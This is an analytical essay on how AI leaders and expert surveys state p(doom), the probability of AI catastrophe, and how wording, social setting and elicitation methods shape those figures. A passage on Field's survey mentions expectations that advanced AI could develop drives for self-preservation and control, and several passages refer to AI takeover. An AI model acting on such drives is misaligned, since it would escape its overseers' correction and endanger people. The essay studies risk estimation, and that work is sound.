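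In June 2024 he gave two figures in a question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as saying, "I actually think the risk [of the existential threat] is more than 50 percent." He added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He thought something like 10 to 20 percent was a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

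Forecasters call the two things he was describing an independent impression and an all-things-considered view. An independent impression is what a person would believe on her own reading of the evidence, ignoring what others think. An all-things-considered view is what she believes after giving weight to their opinions. Suppose an accountant adds up a column of figures and gets one total, while four equally careful colleagues all get another. She checks her work and finds no mistake. Her independent impression is still that her total is right, but all things considered she should think it is probably wrong, because one person is more likely to make a mistake than four people are to make the same one.

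On this account, Hinton's credence is 10 to 20 percent, and the figure above 50 is one input to it. His words don't quite fit, though. He said that he "actually" thinks the risk is above 50 percent, and he gave the disagreement of others as a reason for not *saying* so. His colleagues' doubts may really have lowered his confidence. Or he may still put the risk above 50 percent and quote the lower number in public because it sounds more reasonable or represents his field better. In that case, 10 to 20 percent is a figure relayed from others, and he has a different credence that he seldom mentions. One could find out by asking him which number he would rely on if nobody would ever hear it.

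Even if it is deference, 10 to 20 percent reveals little about how far he defers. Take his own impression as 50 percent, suppose that the people he has in mind average 5 percent, and let him end up at 15. If he averages the percentages, giving himself weight w, then

w × 50 + (1 − w) × 5 = 15

and w is about 0.22, so he counts himself as roughly one voice in four or five. But he might average the log-odds instead. The odds corresponding to 50, 5 and 15 percent are 1:1, 1:19 and 3:17, and their natural logarithms are 0, −2.94 and −1.73. Now (1 − w) × 2.94 = 1.73, and w is about 0.41, so his own judgement gets two-fifths of all the weight. Hinton almost certainly did no such sum. The point is only that the same 15 percent can come from a man who largely trusts the others or from one who trusts himself nearly as much as everyone else together.

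The result also depends on him knowing what other people think. He seems to have been wrong about at least one of them, Yudkowsky, whom he described as "99.999" percent confident of disaster. *If Anyone Builds It* corrects this claim and calls that figure "an insane degree of confidence".

Hinton's 10 to 20 percent also poses a problem for listeners who want to pool expert opinion themselves. LeCun, an old friend of Hinton's, considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton has presumably already moved toward him, so averaging LeCun's opinion with that range counts LeCun twice. Hinton's figure above 50 percent is more useful for pooling, though the lower range may be better for finding out what he would tell a friend to expect. If Anyone Builds It prints only the higher figure and news reports mostly print only the lower range, and both quote him correctly.

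### "Not really, 10% to 20%"

In December 2024 Hinton appeared on the BBC's *Today* programme, guest-edited that day by the former chancellor Sajid Javid. Hinton had earlier put the chance of catastrophe at one in ten, and he was asked whether he had changed his analysis. "Not really, 10% to 20%," he said. Javid remarked, "you're going up," and Hinton replied, "If anything", before explaining that humans have never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves. The exchange is in *AI vs hoomans* (2024).

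Hinton said "Not really" even though he had just replaced 10 percent with a range that reached twice as high, so he regarded this as no change. Someone with a sharp credence of 0.1 would have noticed the difference, but someone who uses both expressions to mean "a serious chance, well short of even" would consider them the same answer. Hinton had also given the range at METR six months before, so Javid may have heard a rise in risk when Hinton was only putting his estimate more loosely. ZME Science reported the reply as a chilling "10% to 20%" and left out "Not really".

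In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that the chance of AI systems becoming much smarter than people and taking control was "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". He claimed that pretty much all the experts could agree on that, though the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has given a figure outside that range, 99.99 percent. Hinton then narrowed his estimate to "sort of 10% to 20%", which he called a "wild guess" (Nolan, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*).

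Hinton seems to talk about doom as if it had a true probability, which experts can narrow only to somewhere between 1 and 99 percent. His phrasing suggests this, because people don't normally say that their own degree of belief is "very likely" above 1 percent, though they can say it of a quantity in the world that they are trying to guess, such as the number of beans in a jar. Such a guess still constrains his credence. Someone who thought every value between 1 and 99 equally likely should be 50 percent confident of doom, so if 10 to 20 percent is also his credence, he must consider the low values much more likely than the high ones, for reasons he didn't give.

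In a July 2025 interview, Nicholas Thompson asked Hinton whether he put the chance of some catastrophe befalling humanity at "about 20% in the next 20 years", as his public comments suggested. "More or less, yes," Hinton answered. "Obviously, these numbers are all just gut feelings." He said there was no really good way to estimate any of them. The summary above the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) describes Hinton as "estimating a 20% chance", although Thompson supplied both the number and the twenty-year period and Hinton only roughly agreed.

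Confusion in that conversation over whether 20 percent was the share of people AI would devour ended with a clear statement that it was the chance of AI devouring all of them. So he had a definite proposition in mind, but meant the number only roughly. He used another number the same way when he admitted that his old forecast about AI replacing radiologists had been wrong by about a factor of three, and immediately added that he didn't mean exactly three.

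In September 2026, when Hubinger was being widely quoted, Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". Axios prints this comment directly after Hinton's own figure of 10 to 20 percent.

He has described the figure as a guess, a gut feeling and a compromise with his colleagues, and none of these describes a precise credence. By his own account, he is partly relaying his colleagues' views, and since he thinks the evidence excludes so little, the figure also stands for a wide range. He can't be working it out anew each time, because he has repeated it for more than two years. His figure above 50 percent sounds most like a report of a belief he already held, but he told his audience he doesn't usually give it.

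### Agreeing with Musk

Hinton introduced his figure of 10 to 20 percent in April 2025 by saying that he was "in the unfortunate position of happening to agree with Elon Musk". Their agreement makes the range more convincing only if they reached it separately.

"Happening to agree" suggests that Hinton and Musk reached their figures independently, and Hinton had given the range at METR ten months before he brought up Musk. But he had explained it there by the opinions of everyone he knew. If Musk's opinion was one of them, or if Musk took his number from Hinton, the more obvious authority, then their agreement would not be independent confirmation. If two researchers have independent impressions of 5 and 35 percent, talk, and each move to the midpoint, both will then say 20. A journalist who interviews them separately would find them in perfect agreement and have no way of discovering that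 their original impressions differed by a factor of seven.

It is hard to tell what Musk believes. Several Axios articles report that he put the risk "as high as 20%", which is an upper limit, but one from September 2026 reports "around 20%", which is a central value. In July 2025, after his company released its model Grok 4, he gave no number but said "Most likely it'll be good." He added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be, since he would at least like to be alive to see it. "Most likely" is compatible with a risk of 2, 20 or 40 percent. These statements don't show whether the figure is his own credence or one he picked up.

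The numbers could converge without anyone copying a particular person. Amodei said 10 or 20 percent in 2023, and Axios later described his range as being in the "same neighborhood" as Musk's. Reporters like to compare the figures, so anyone asked now has probably seen how others answered. Next to those answers, 2 or 60 percent needs defending and a figure between 10 and 20 doesn't, so people could settle on that range in a way that looks just like independent agreement.

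### Speakers who resist the number

Jan Leike did not come up with the range of 10 to 90 percent that lists of p(doom) values often credit to him. Rob Wiblin interviewed him in the summer of 2023, when Leike was head of alignment at OpenAI, for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Wiblin asked whether he would "venture to say" what his p(doom) was, explained the term as the probability of "a very bad outcome from AI", and asked whether it had gone up or down over the past year.

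Leike didn't think the question was useful. He said his answer would reflect his "current mood" much more than anything about the world. An accurate probability would require adding up a huge number of ways the future might go, and he would rather ask how people could make things better. Wiblin said he hadn't spent much time trying to pin down his own p(doom), but guessed that it was between 10 and 90 percent, which was enough for him to know that the problem was important and not hopeless. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too."

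The interviewer made the remark about not having pinned the number down, although it sounds like Leike's, and If Anyone Builds It correctly attributes it to the interviewer. Leike's own comment, that his answer depends on his mood, is stronger because it implies that he expects to give a different number next week from the same evidence. Someone who merely hasn't pinned down a number may still have one that more thought would reveal.

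Leike's range fits that description, since going from 10 to 90 percent takes the odds from 1:9 to 9:1, a factor of 81. The range may be wider than his actual opinion, because moments later he said that his team's approach to alignment was "pretty likely going to work". If he meant that, values near 90 percent ought to seem too high to him, unless he expected disaster from something other than a failure of alignment. He was politely agreeing with his host and had no reason to narrow the range. His is the clearest example here of a range used as a label for uncertainty, and he says himself that any single number would have been constructed on the spot.

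Demis Hassabis refused to give a number when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked for his p(doom) in 2025, almost two hours into their conversation. Fridman called it a "ridiculous question" and explained p(doom) as the probability that human civilisation destroys itself. Hassabis said that he had no such number because "it would imply a level of precision that is not there", and that he didn't know how other people were getting theirs. He would say only that the risk was "definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible". He added that nobody knows how capable these systems will become, how fast, or how easy they will be to control, and that researchers should use the scientific method to define the risks more precisely. His answer took more than two minutes, according to the timestamps in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*.

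His reason justifies not saying "12 percent", but it is a weaker reason for giving no numbers at all, since he could have given a range as wide as Leike's and implied hardly any precision. His uncertainty about each of those factors fits an imprecise credence, and "non-negligible" rules out the very lowest values, but he gave no upper limit. He may have a rough range in mind and prefer not to share it. As the head of a company that builds these systems, he would have reason to withhold it, but nothing in the interview shows that he is doing so.

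Fridman had raised the subject with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, about a month earlier, and had mentioned that his own p(doom) was about 10 percent. Pichai didn't give a figure. He said he was "optimistic on the p(doom) scenarios", but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Axios summarises his argument as being that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally and prevent the catastrophe.

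This makes sense if there are two probabilities, the risk before anyone responds to it and the risk that remains afterwards. Suppose the first is 40 percent and an alarmed world averts nine catastrophes out of ten, leaving 4 percent. If the first were only 10 percent and a complacent world averted three in ten, 7 percent would remain. With these invented numbers, the more dangerous technology leaves people safer. Pichai could therefore hold both opinions, and a single number for either risk would have misrepresented him. He may also have wanted to sound hopeful and responsible in the same sentence. His words show that he distinguishes the two risks, but not that he has put a number on either.

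Sam Altman of OpenAI has also preferred words to numbers. In an interview published in October 2025 he described the risk as "big enough to take seriously", and he has told Axios that developers are "just sailing in unknown waters". Compilers of p(doom) lists enter both him and Hassabis as ">0%". This leaves out most of the little they said, because a risk of one in a billion is also greater than zero, and nobody would call it non-negligible or big enough to take seriously.

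### What the setting contributes

The interviewers strongly influenced these answers. Hinton laughed when Silva-Braga offered him the chance to laugh the question off. Fridman called his own question ridiculous, and Hassabis agreed that p(doom) was "a little bit of ridiculous notion". Leike accepted a range that Wiblin proposed. Hinton accepted Thompson's suggestion of 20 percent, and fourteen months later he found a Newsnight interviewer's suggestion of 10 percent not unreasonable either.

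Hinton's last two replies are consistent with each other. If the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent in each of two decades, the chance of getting through both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, which leaves a 19 percent risk over twenty years. He may have a stable view of the annual risk and recognise numbers that match it. But both interviewers chose their figures from what he and others had already said in public, and someone who thinks of 10 to 20 percent as a gut feeling would probably also have said "more or less" to 15 or 25 percent over twenty years. The interviewers would have learned more by offering him a number that he ought to reject.

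Speakers in live conversation also have very little time to work out a figure. In 2023 an interviewer asked Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, for the probability of "Victoria Krakovna dying from AI before 2100". She said that 2100 was very far away and then answered, "off the top of my head, I would say like 20 percent or something". She was plainly making up an estimate on the spot. She works on this subject, so the estimate may be well informed, but she can't have had a figure ready for her own death by that date.

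Many people who work in AI, though, do have a figure ready, and the reason may be social. *If Anyone Builds It* reports an impression that many people in Silicon Valley trade p(doom) numbers "a bit like baseball ...", and describes them doing so at parties as if the numbers belonged to a fun science fiction story. The impression is not survey evidence, but the people reporting it are very worried themselves and want the public to take such numbers seriously, so they had little to gain by making the numbers look frivolous.

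If they are right, a quick and confident answer is weaker evidence of a considered belief than it seems. Where everyone is expected to have a number, a newcomer who wants to belong will pick one. She may later come to believe it, but until then the figure she gives interviewers doesn't reflect a credence, and from outside she is hard to tell apart from a colleague who spent a year thinking about the question. None of the speakers here has said he got his number this way, and Amodei's "I really hate that term" suggests that he, at least, dislikes the custom.

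The custom may also affect which numbers people choose. In 2011, long before people discussed p(doom) at parties, an interviewer asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, for the probability that badly done AI would lead to human extinction. He took the question to be about the first year after something like human-level AI. "I don't know," he replied. "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. His range runs from half of Hinton's lower figure to more than double Hinton's upper one, and Legg had no usual answer to fall back on. One old interview can't establish that today's speakers would differ as widely if they hadn't heard each other. Testing that would require collecting their answers before they talked to each other.

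## Do such figures hold up when the question is asked with care?

Researchers who study forecasting usually use structured elicitation, in which an organiser controls the wording of the question, the form of the answer, the time people have and what they hear from one another before they commit to an answer.

Suppose an organiser wants to know how likely twenty specialists think an AI catastrophe is. She first defines what would count as one and sets a date, so that they all answer the same question. Then she has them practise on quantities she can look up, such as the length of a river or last year's steel production. They give ranges that they are 90 percent sure contain the answer, and she tells them how often they were right. Those whose ranges contained it only half the time learn to widen them. Each specialist then estimates the chance of catastrophe, alone and in writing, with reasons.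 The organiser circulates the estimates and reasons without names, so that a doctoral student can contradict a Nobel laureate, and everybody revises in private. She may repeat the exchange once or twice before taking the median.

In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, which IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes. Over three rounds, the experts rated AI risks anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning and revised their ratings. The study defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

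A question asked on stage, like the one Jim VandeHei put to Dario Amodei, involves almost none of these steps. The interviewer gives no definition of "p(doom)" and no date, the guest answers aloud, and nobody asks him again a week later to see whether his answer has changed.

Researchers can test whether a doom estimate is stable by changing the wording of the question or letting people argue for weeks, though such care can't make the estimate accurate.

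### The same question in different words

Katja Grace has led four large surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Respondents fill in a questionnaire once, without practice or discussion, so the surveys only partly count as structured elicitation. But they are large enough to give different people different versions of a question. In 2023 each respondent saw one of three questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

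| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could ruin humanity, since people might also use obedient AI to do it. Answers to the question about control should therefore have been no higher than answers to the question about AI advances in general, but they were higher. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a hundred surveys if the two groups held the same opinions. In 2022, with only about 150 people per question, the medians were also 5 percent for the general question and 10 percent for the control question.

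No respondent contradicted herself, because nobody saw both questions. But if they had been reporting credences they already held, then with groups this large, the one asked about the broader event should have given the higher probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found the same reversal in the 1980s, when people rated a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake as more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Naming a cause makes an event easier to imagine, and people seem to rely on that ease when they work out an answer.

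A more charitable explanation is that hurried respondents may have misread the question about control as "If humans can't control advanced AI, how likely is it to destroy them?" Ten percent would be a rather low answer to that question. If enough respondents read it that way, their beliefs may have been consistent even though they misunderstood the question. Either way, the 10 percent depended on a few words in the question, and quoting the figure alone leaves them out.

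Most of the 2023 respondents also answered a question in another format. They had to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, will exist one day, and divide 100 percent among its possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 9 percent to "extremely bad" effects, with extinction as the example. This is hard to reconcile with the average of 16.2 percent for the general question, because extremely bad effects include extinction and respondents were assuming that the machines would exist. For the averages to be consistent, at least 7 of those 16 points would have to come from AI that never reaches that level. The format probably lowered the answers, because anyone dividing up 100 percent has to leave some for good outcomes. Both questions had a median of 5 percent, though, so the difference comes mostly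 from people who gave large figures.

Answers about timing depend even more on how the question is asked. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for machine intelligence of this kind to become 10, 50 and 90 percent likely, and they put the 50 percent point 17 years away. Others gave the probability that it would exist within a fixed number of years, and their answers implied a 50 percent point 34 years away. Both groups were describing the same curve of probability over time.

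Grace's team fielded its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general extinction question had doubled from 5 to 10 percent, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The doubling overstates the change, because people mostly answer in round numbers and the median jumps from 5 to 10 as soon as slightly more than half of them say 10 or above. In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave a figure of at least 10 percent. In 2024, 51 percent did across all versions of the question.

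The researchers also still disagreed widely. According to the commentator Richard Hanania, a quarter of the 2024 respondents gave a figure of 1 percent or less, and a quarter gave 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything and that outsiders have no expert consensus to trust.

According to Portfolio, the three versions together had a mean of 18.2 percent in 2024, almost the same as the general question alone. This doesn't show that wording had stopped mattering. The 2023 answers, pooled the same way, have a mean of 16.6 percent, also close to that year's general question, because the high answers about control and the low ones about the next century cancel out. The timing answers from 2024 still depended on wording. Respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automated until 2098.

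The Delphi experts also ranked risks differently depending on the question. The risk of overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it came 20th of 24 when they rated severity, but eighth when they chose the three risks that worried them most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper on the study, suggests that some risks outside a person's expertise may come to mind more easily. The two rankings may still be consistent, because someone can worry most about a moderate harm that seems almost certain, so a ranking of worries shouldn't be read as a ranking of severity.

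### Seven boxes at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a Harvard book talk by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the anonymous answers that 89 people gave both before and after the talk.

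They used the general AI Impacts question but added an instruction to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention". Instead of writing a number, people chose one of seven boxes: under 5 percent, 5–20, 20–40, 40–60, 60–80, 80–95 and above 95. Each box had a verbal label, and the one for 40–60 was "roughly a coin flip". Before the talk, the median answer fell in that box. The mean, calculated from the boxes' midpoints, was 50.5 percent, about three times the AI researchers' mean in 2023.

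Kestin and Soares offer several reasons. People who spend an evening on a book with that title are probably more worried than most. AI had advanced a great deal since 2023. The added assumption rules out futures in which governments step in, so it should raise anyone's estimate. The boxes may also have contributed, and they deserve more suspicion than they usually get. The coin-flip box is the fourth of seven, and someone with no idea is likely to look to the middle. Three boxes lie above 60 percent, which suggests that such answers are ordinary. The lowest box covers both one in a million and 4 percent.

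The two researchers changed the audience, the assumption and the answer format at once, so nobody can tell how much each change affected the answers. They could have measured the effect of the format by giving half the audience the boxes and the other half a blank line.

After the event, 29 people chose a higher box than before, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one. The mean rose to 56.9 percent and the median moved up a box. Of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject, 9 went up and none went down. Of the 10 self-described experts, 2 went down and none went up.

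Newcomers who hear an argument for the first time have more to respond to than people who have heard it for years, so this movement isn't a sign that the original answers were meaningless. They also became more confident, which Kestin and Soares count as evidence that their beliefs really changed. But the same pattern would appear if people went along with a persuasive speaker for an evening, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study. A second survey a month later would have helped to distinguish between these explanations. The 54 unchanged answers aren't strong evidence of stability either, because someone who went from 41 to 59 percent would have ticked the same box both times.

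### Estimates that survive argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and test predictions, has given people much more time to change their minds. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 169 forecasters spent months estimating dangers to humanity, first alone and then in teams, where they could argue. Some were specialists. Others were superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. Participants could earn money by persuading others. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few minds changed, even among the most active participants.

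The superforecasters' median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the specialists' was about 3 percent. Both are very different from the figures that executives give on stage.

Some of this stability may be due to inattention, since participants who never read the other side's arguments would keep their numbers whether or not they were sound. One participant said afterwards that only about a third of his group joined the discussion. Another recalled people entering a higher probability for an event by 2030 than for the same event by 2050, which cannot be right.

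*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the institute's next project, in which 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) gives 25 and 0.1 percent for two such groups, which are probably the same people's estimates before the discussion. If so, the two sides moved slightly closer, but their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 100.

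They also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers will be known by 2030 and would change their estimates most. This exercise is demanding because a person's answers have to be consistent. Suppose a participant whose estimate is 20 percent thinks an event is as likely as not, and says it would raise her estimate to 30. Her estimate then has to fall to 10 if the event doesn't happen, because the two possible estimates must average 20. Someone who uses "20 percent" to mean "very worrying" would have no reason to accept that constraint.

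*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that one of the best cruxes would close only about 1 point of the roughly 20-point gap. Most of the disagreement therefore doesn't depend on anything the two sides expect to learn soon. In the same summary, the median forecasts of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, defined more broadly than existential catastrophe, were 40 percent for the concerned and 30 percent for the sceptics.

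The sceptics' 30 percent is some of the best evidence that their numbers were about definite propositions. Their figure rose from 0.12 percent, a factor of 250, when the question covered a broader outcome and a longer period. If they had said 0.12 percent merely to express a cheerful attitude to AI, they should have given a low figure for any AI disaster. The concerned group's figure only doubled, but it had much less room to rise.

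*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) offers one explanation of why arguments change people's minds so little. Field asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed with nine statements, before and after they read a short text, and found that their opinions clustered. Those who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that humans could always switch off a misbehaving AI. Others expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and took catastrophe more seriously. If a person's estimate rests on several opinions that support each other, refuting one of them still leaves the others to support the estimate.

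Many of Field's respondents, however, knew little of the debate. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as power or their own survival. Some of their opinions also seem to conflict. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence is "too far away to be worth worrying about", so at least 19 percent must have agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes from simpler AI, or they may have agreed with each statement because it sounded reasonable on its own.

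A figure can survive argument and still rest on almost no evidence. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which an observer has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The die must have a star on at least one face and could have stars on as many as four. Asked for the probability of a star, the observer might say one in three, because a third of the faces she has seen have one, but that answer doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

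Lohn proposes that experts divide 100 percent among certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. An expert who says 25 percent might mean 25, 75 and 0. She could also mean 0.1, 0.3 and 99.6, since 0.1 is a quarter of the 0.4 percent that she doesn't assign to ignorance. In the second case her 25 percent is very unstable, because reducing her certainty of safety from 0.3 to 0.2 percent raises it to 33. Lohn suggests asking two more questions, about the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and of the evidence against it. The answers would help to identify figures that stand for a very wide range. But people who struggle to give one number may not do better with three, and it's hard to see how anyone could tell 0.3 percent certainty from 0.2.

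### Rewarding care when nobody can check the answer

Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about human extinction, so reciprocal scoring pays her for how closely she predicts the median estimate of another group of skilled forecasters. That group is predicting her group's median in turn.

Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the square of the difference, in percentage points, between her prediction and the other group's median. If that median is 3, her penalty is 289 (17²) for saying 20 and 1 for saying 4. The hope is that, when each group knows the other is made up of careful people, the best way to predict the other's answer is to work out the right answer.

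But the method rewards her for predicting the others' opinion, even if she thinks it is wrong. If she believes the risk is 20 percent and expects the others to say 3, she should answer 3, and someone may later quote that as her view. An organiser can avoid this by asking separately for her own estimate, but then the reward doesn't apply to that estimate. The method also gives high scores to a group whose members all make the same mistake.

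*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the people in the persuasion tournament who best predicted others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe. That might mean that better forecasters are less worried, since there is some evidence that people who predict others' views well also do well on short-range questions. It is unknown whether this holds for events decades away. The pattern could also arise without any difference in forecasting skill. If most participants gave low figures, those in the majority would have scored well by assuming that others agreed with them.

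Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misreport. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same kinds of people repeatedly. Panellists predicted what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that AI most resembled a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert said 23 percent, and the institute's report at first presented this as the probability of the scenario itself. The institute changed the wording after criticism, according to an update under *Introducing LEAP*. The blogger titotal apparently played an important part in that criticism.

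Two panellists could both answer 23 percent while expecting different outcomes. One is sure that 2030 will be ambiguous and that 23 percent of her colleagues will call progress rapid, while most will not. Another thinks there is a 23 percent chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will call it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to.

### When AI systems answer

Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of superforecasters, is also involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems estimate the chances of a series of disasters, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of the world's population (Harford 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). People can observe the smaller disasters, so the systems can build a track record on them. A good record might be some evidence of how well they forecast the larger risks, though a system that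 predicts industrial accidents well could still be hopeless at predicting an AI takeover.

AIRO's forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5 percent by 2050. These numbers are at least consistent with each other, since the longer period has the higher limit and AI's share doesn't exceed the total.

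In a much simpler exercise, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models the general AI Impacts question. The median answer was the more familiar 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. For the human researchers in 2023, that range was 0 to 70 percent. The question set no deadline and covered permanent disempowerment as well as death, so the models' figure doesn't contradict AIRO's.

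Because the models keep no memory of earlier sessions, Kauk could ask each one the same question five times to check how consistent its answers were. This wouldn't work with a person who remembers her last answer. Only about 54 percent of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models and their settings. The rest came from the same model giving different answers to the identical question. Each answer was therefore partly made up afresh, though it was usually near 10 percent.

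The models' agreement is no reason to believe the figure. Eighteen percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating published estimates from their training data. He also notes that a model's output is not a belief. But the experiment shows how 241 respondents can converge on a much-quoted number without making 241 independent judgements. The same may have happened, to some extent, with people who say 10 to 20 percent.

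### Whose figures pass?

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about a catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median forecasts for AI-related catastrophes of this kind in two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

| Progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
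|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The figures rise with the length of the period and with the speed of progress, as they should. With rapid progress, the experts' median for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 is 15 percent, so AI accounts for two-thirds of it. The institute also calculated AI's share for each expert, and the median was again about two-thirds. People who used 10 percent just to mean "a serious danger" would be very unlikely to have produced this table, though some individuals could have contradicted themselves without it showing in the medians.

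Estimates from two careful panels can be hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks that the Delphi experts rated above 10 percent were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be more than 1 − 0.9^18, or 85 percent. LEAP's experts gave at most a one-in-four chance, by 2031, of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The Delphi definition also covers damage to democracy and privacy. The Delphi risks overlap heavily, since one cyberattack might count under several of them, so the combined chance could be well below 85 percent. The Delphi experts also rated only the risks in their own fields, where specialists may see more danger than outsiders do.

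The strongest evidence for settled credences comes from participants in the adversarial collaboration. Their estimates changed little under sustained argument, changed a great deal when the outcome and period changed, and came with a list of events that would alter them. The LEAP experts, as a group, gave coherent answers to related questions. The institute would have to ask them the same questions again to show that individual panellists' answers are also stable. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, wants to do this for decades. He compares the plan, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, to the surveys that have tracked economists' inflation forecasts since the 1960s.

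The AI Impacts respondents' figures hold up less well. As a group, they give similar answers from year to year when the wording stays the same, but mentioning control doubled their median, and a different format nearly halved their mean. Many of them probably formed an answer only when they read the question. The exact percentages therefore depend partly on how the question is asked, though the respondents' concern may be quite real, and the broad finding that about half of them put the risk at 10 percent or more appeared again in 2024.

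Geoffrey Hinton, Amodei and Elon Musk gave their figures without any of these procedures, so one has to guess which group they resemble. Like the concerned specialists, Hinton and Amodei have thought about the subject for years and have heard the objections, and their figures are similar. A few weeks of structured argument probably wouldn't bring either of them down to 0.1 percent, but a differently worded question could more easily turn 10 percent into 20. A podcast guest who has never thought about the subject in numbers is more like a respondent to the AI Impacts survey, and their figure might move further.

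The comparison is loose even for the specialists. People who volunteer to argue about their estimates for weeks may hold them more firmly than people who don't. AI Impacts thinks its survey underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which it draws its sample. These are the colleagues whose opinions Amodei hears every day.

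## What does the clustering on round numbers show?

Almost everyone who states a p(doom) picks a round number. In late November 2026, a public list of such figures had 39 people on it. Sixteen gave a single value, 14 gave a range, and 9 gave a one-sided bound such as Hubinger's ">10%". Counting both ends of each range and both of Hinton's answers, the list contains 44 numbers strictly between 1 and 99 percent, and 43 of them are multiples of 5. The exception is Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's 12 percent. If people chose whole percentages without favoring round ones, about 9 of the 44 would be multiples of 5. Ten percent appears 11 times, and the only figure between 30 and 70 percent is 50.

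The list is a poor sample of opinion. People get onto it by being well known and having said something quotable, so someone who declines to give a figure, as Sundar Pichai did, may not appear. Four of the figures come from guests on the podcast Doom Debates. The speakers have also heard each other's numbers, and they weren't all answering the same question.

Some of the numbers depend heavily on how the list's compiler interpreted a statement. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is listed with a range of 10 to 90 percent. In 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover under 10 or over 90 percent. He was criticizing other people's confidence, and his own range may have been narrower.

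Still, these problems are unlikely to have produced 43 multiples of 5 out of 44. Survey researchers call this clustering on round values heaping, and they find it on many other subjects. The US Health and Retirement Study, which surveys older Americans, used to ask for the chance of an economic depression within ten years. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) reports that only 1.2 percent of roughly 50,000 responses were not multiples of 5. Even when people were asked the chance that they would lose their own jobs in the next year, the share was only about 3 percent.

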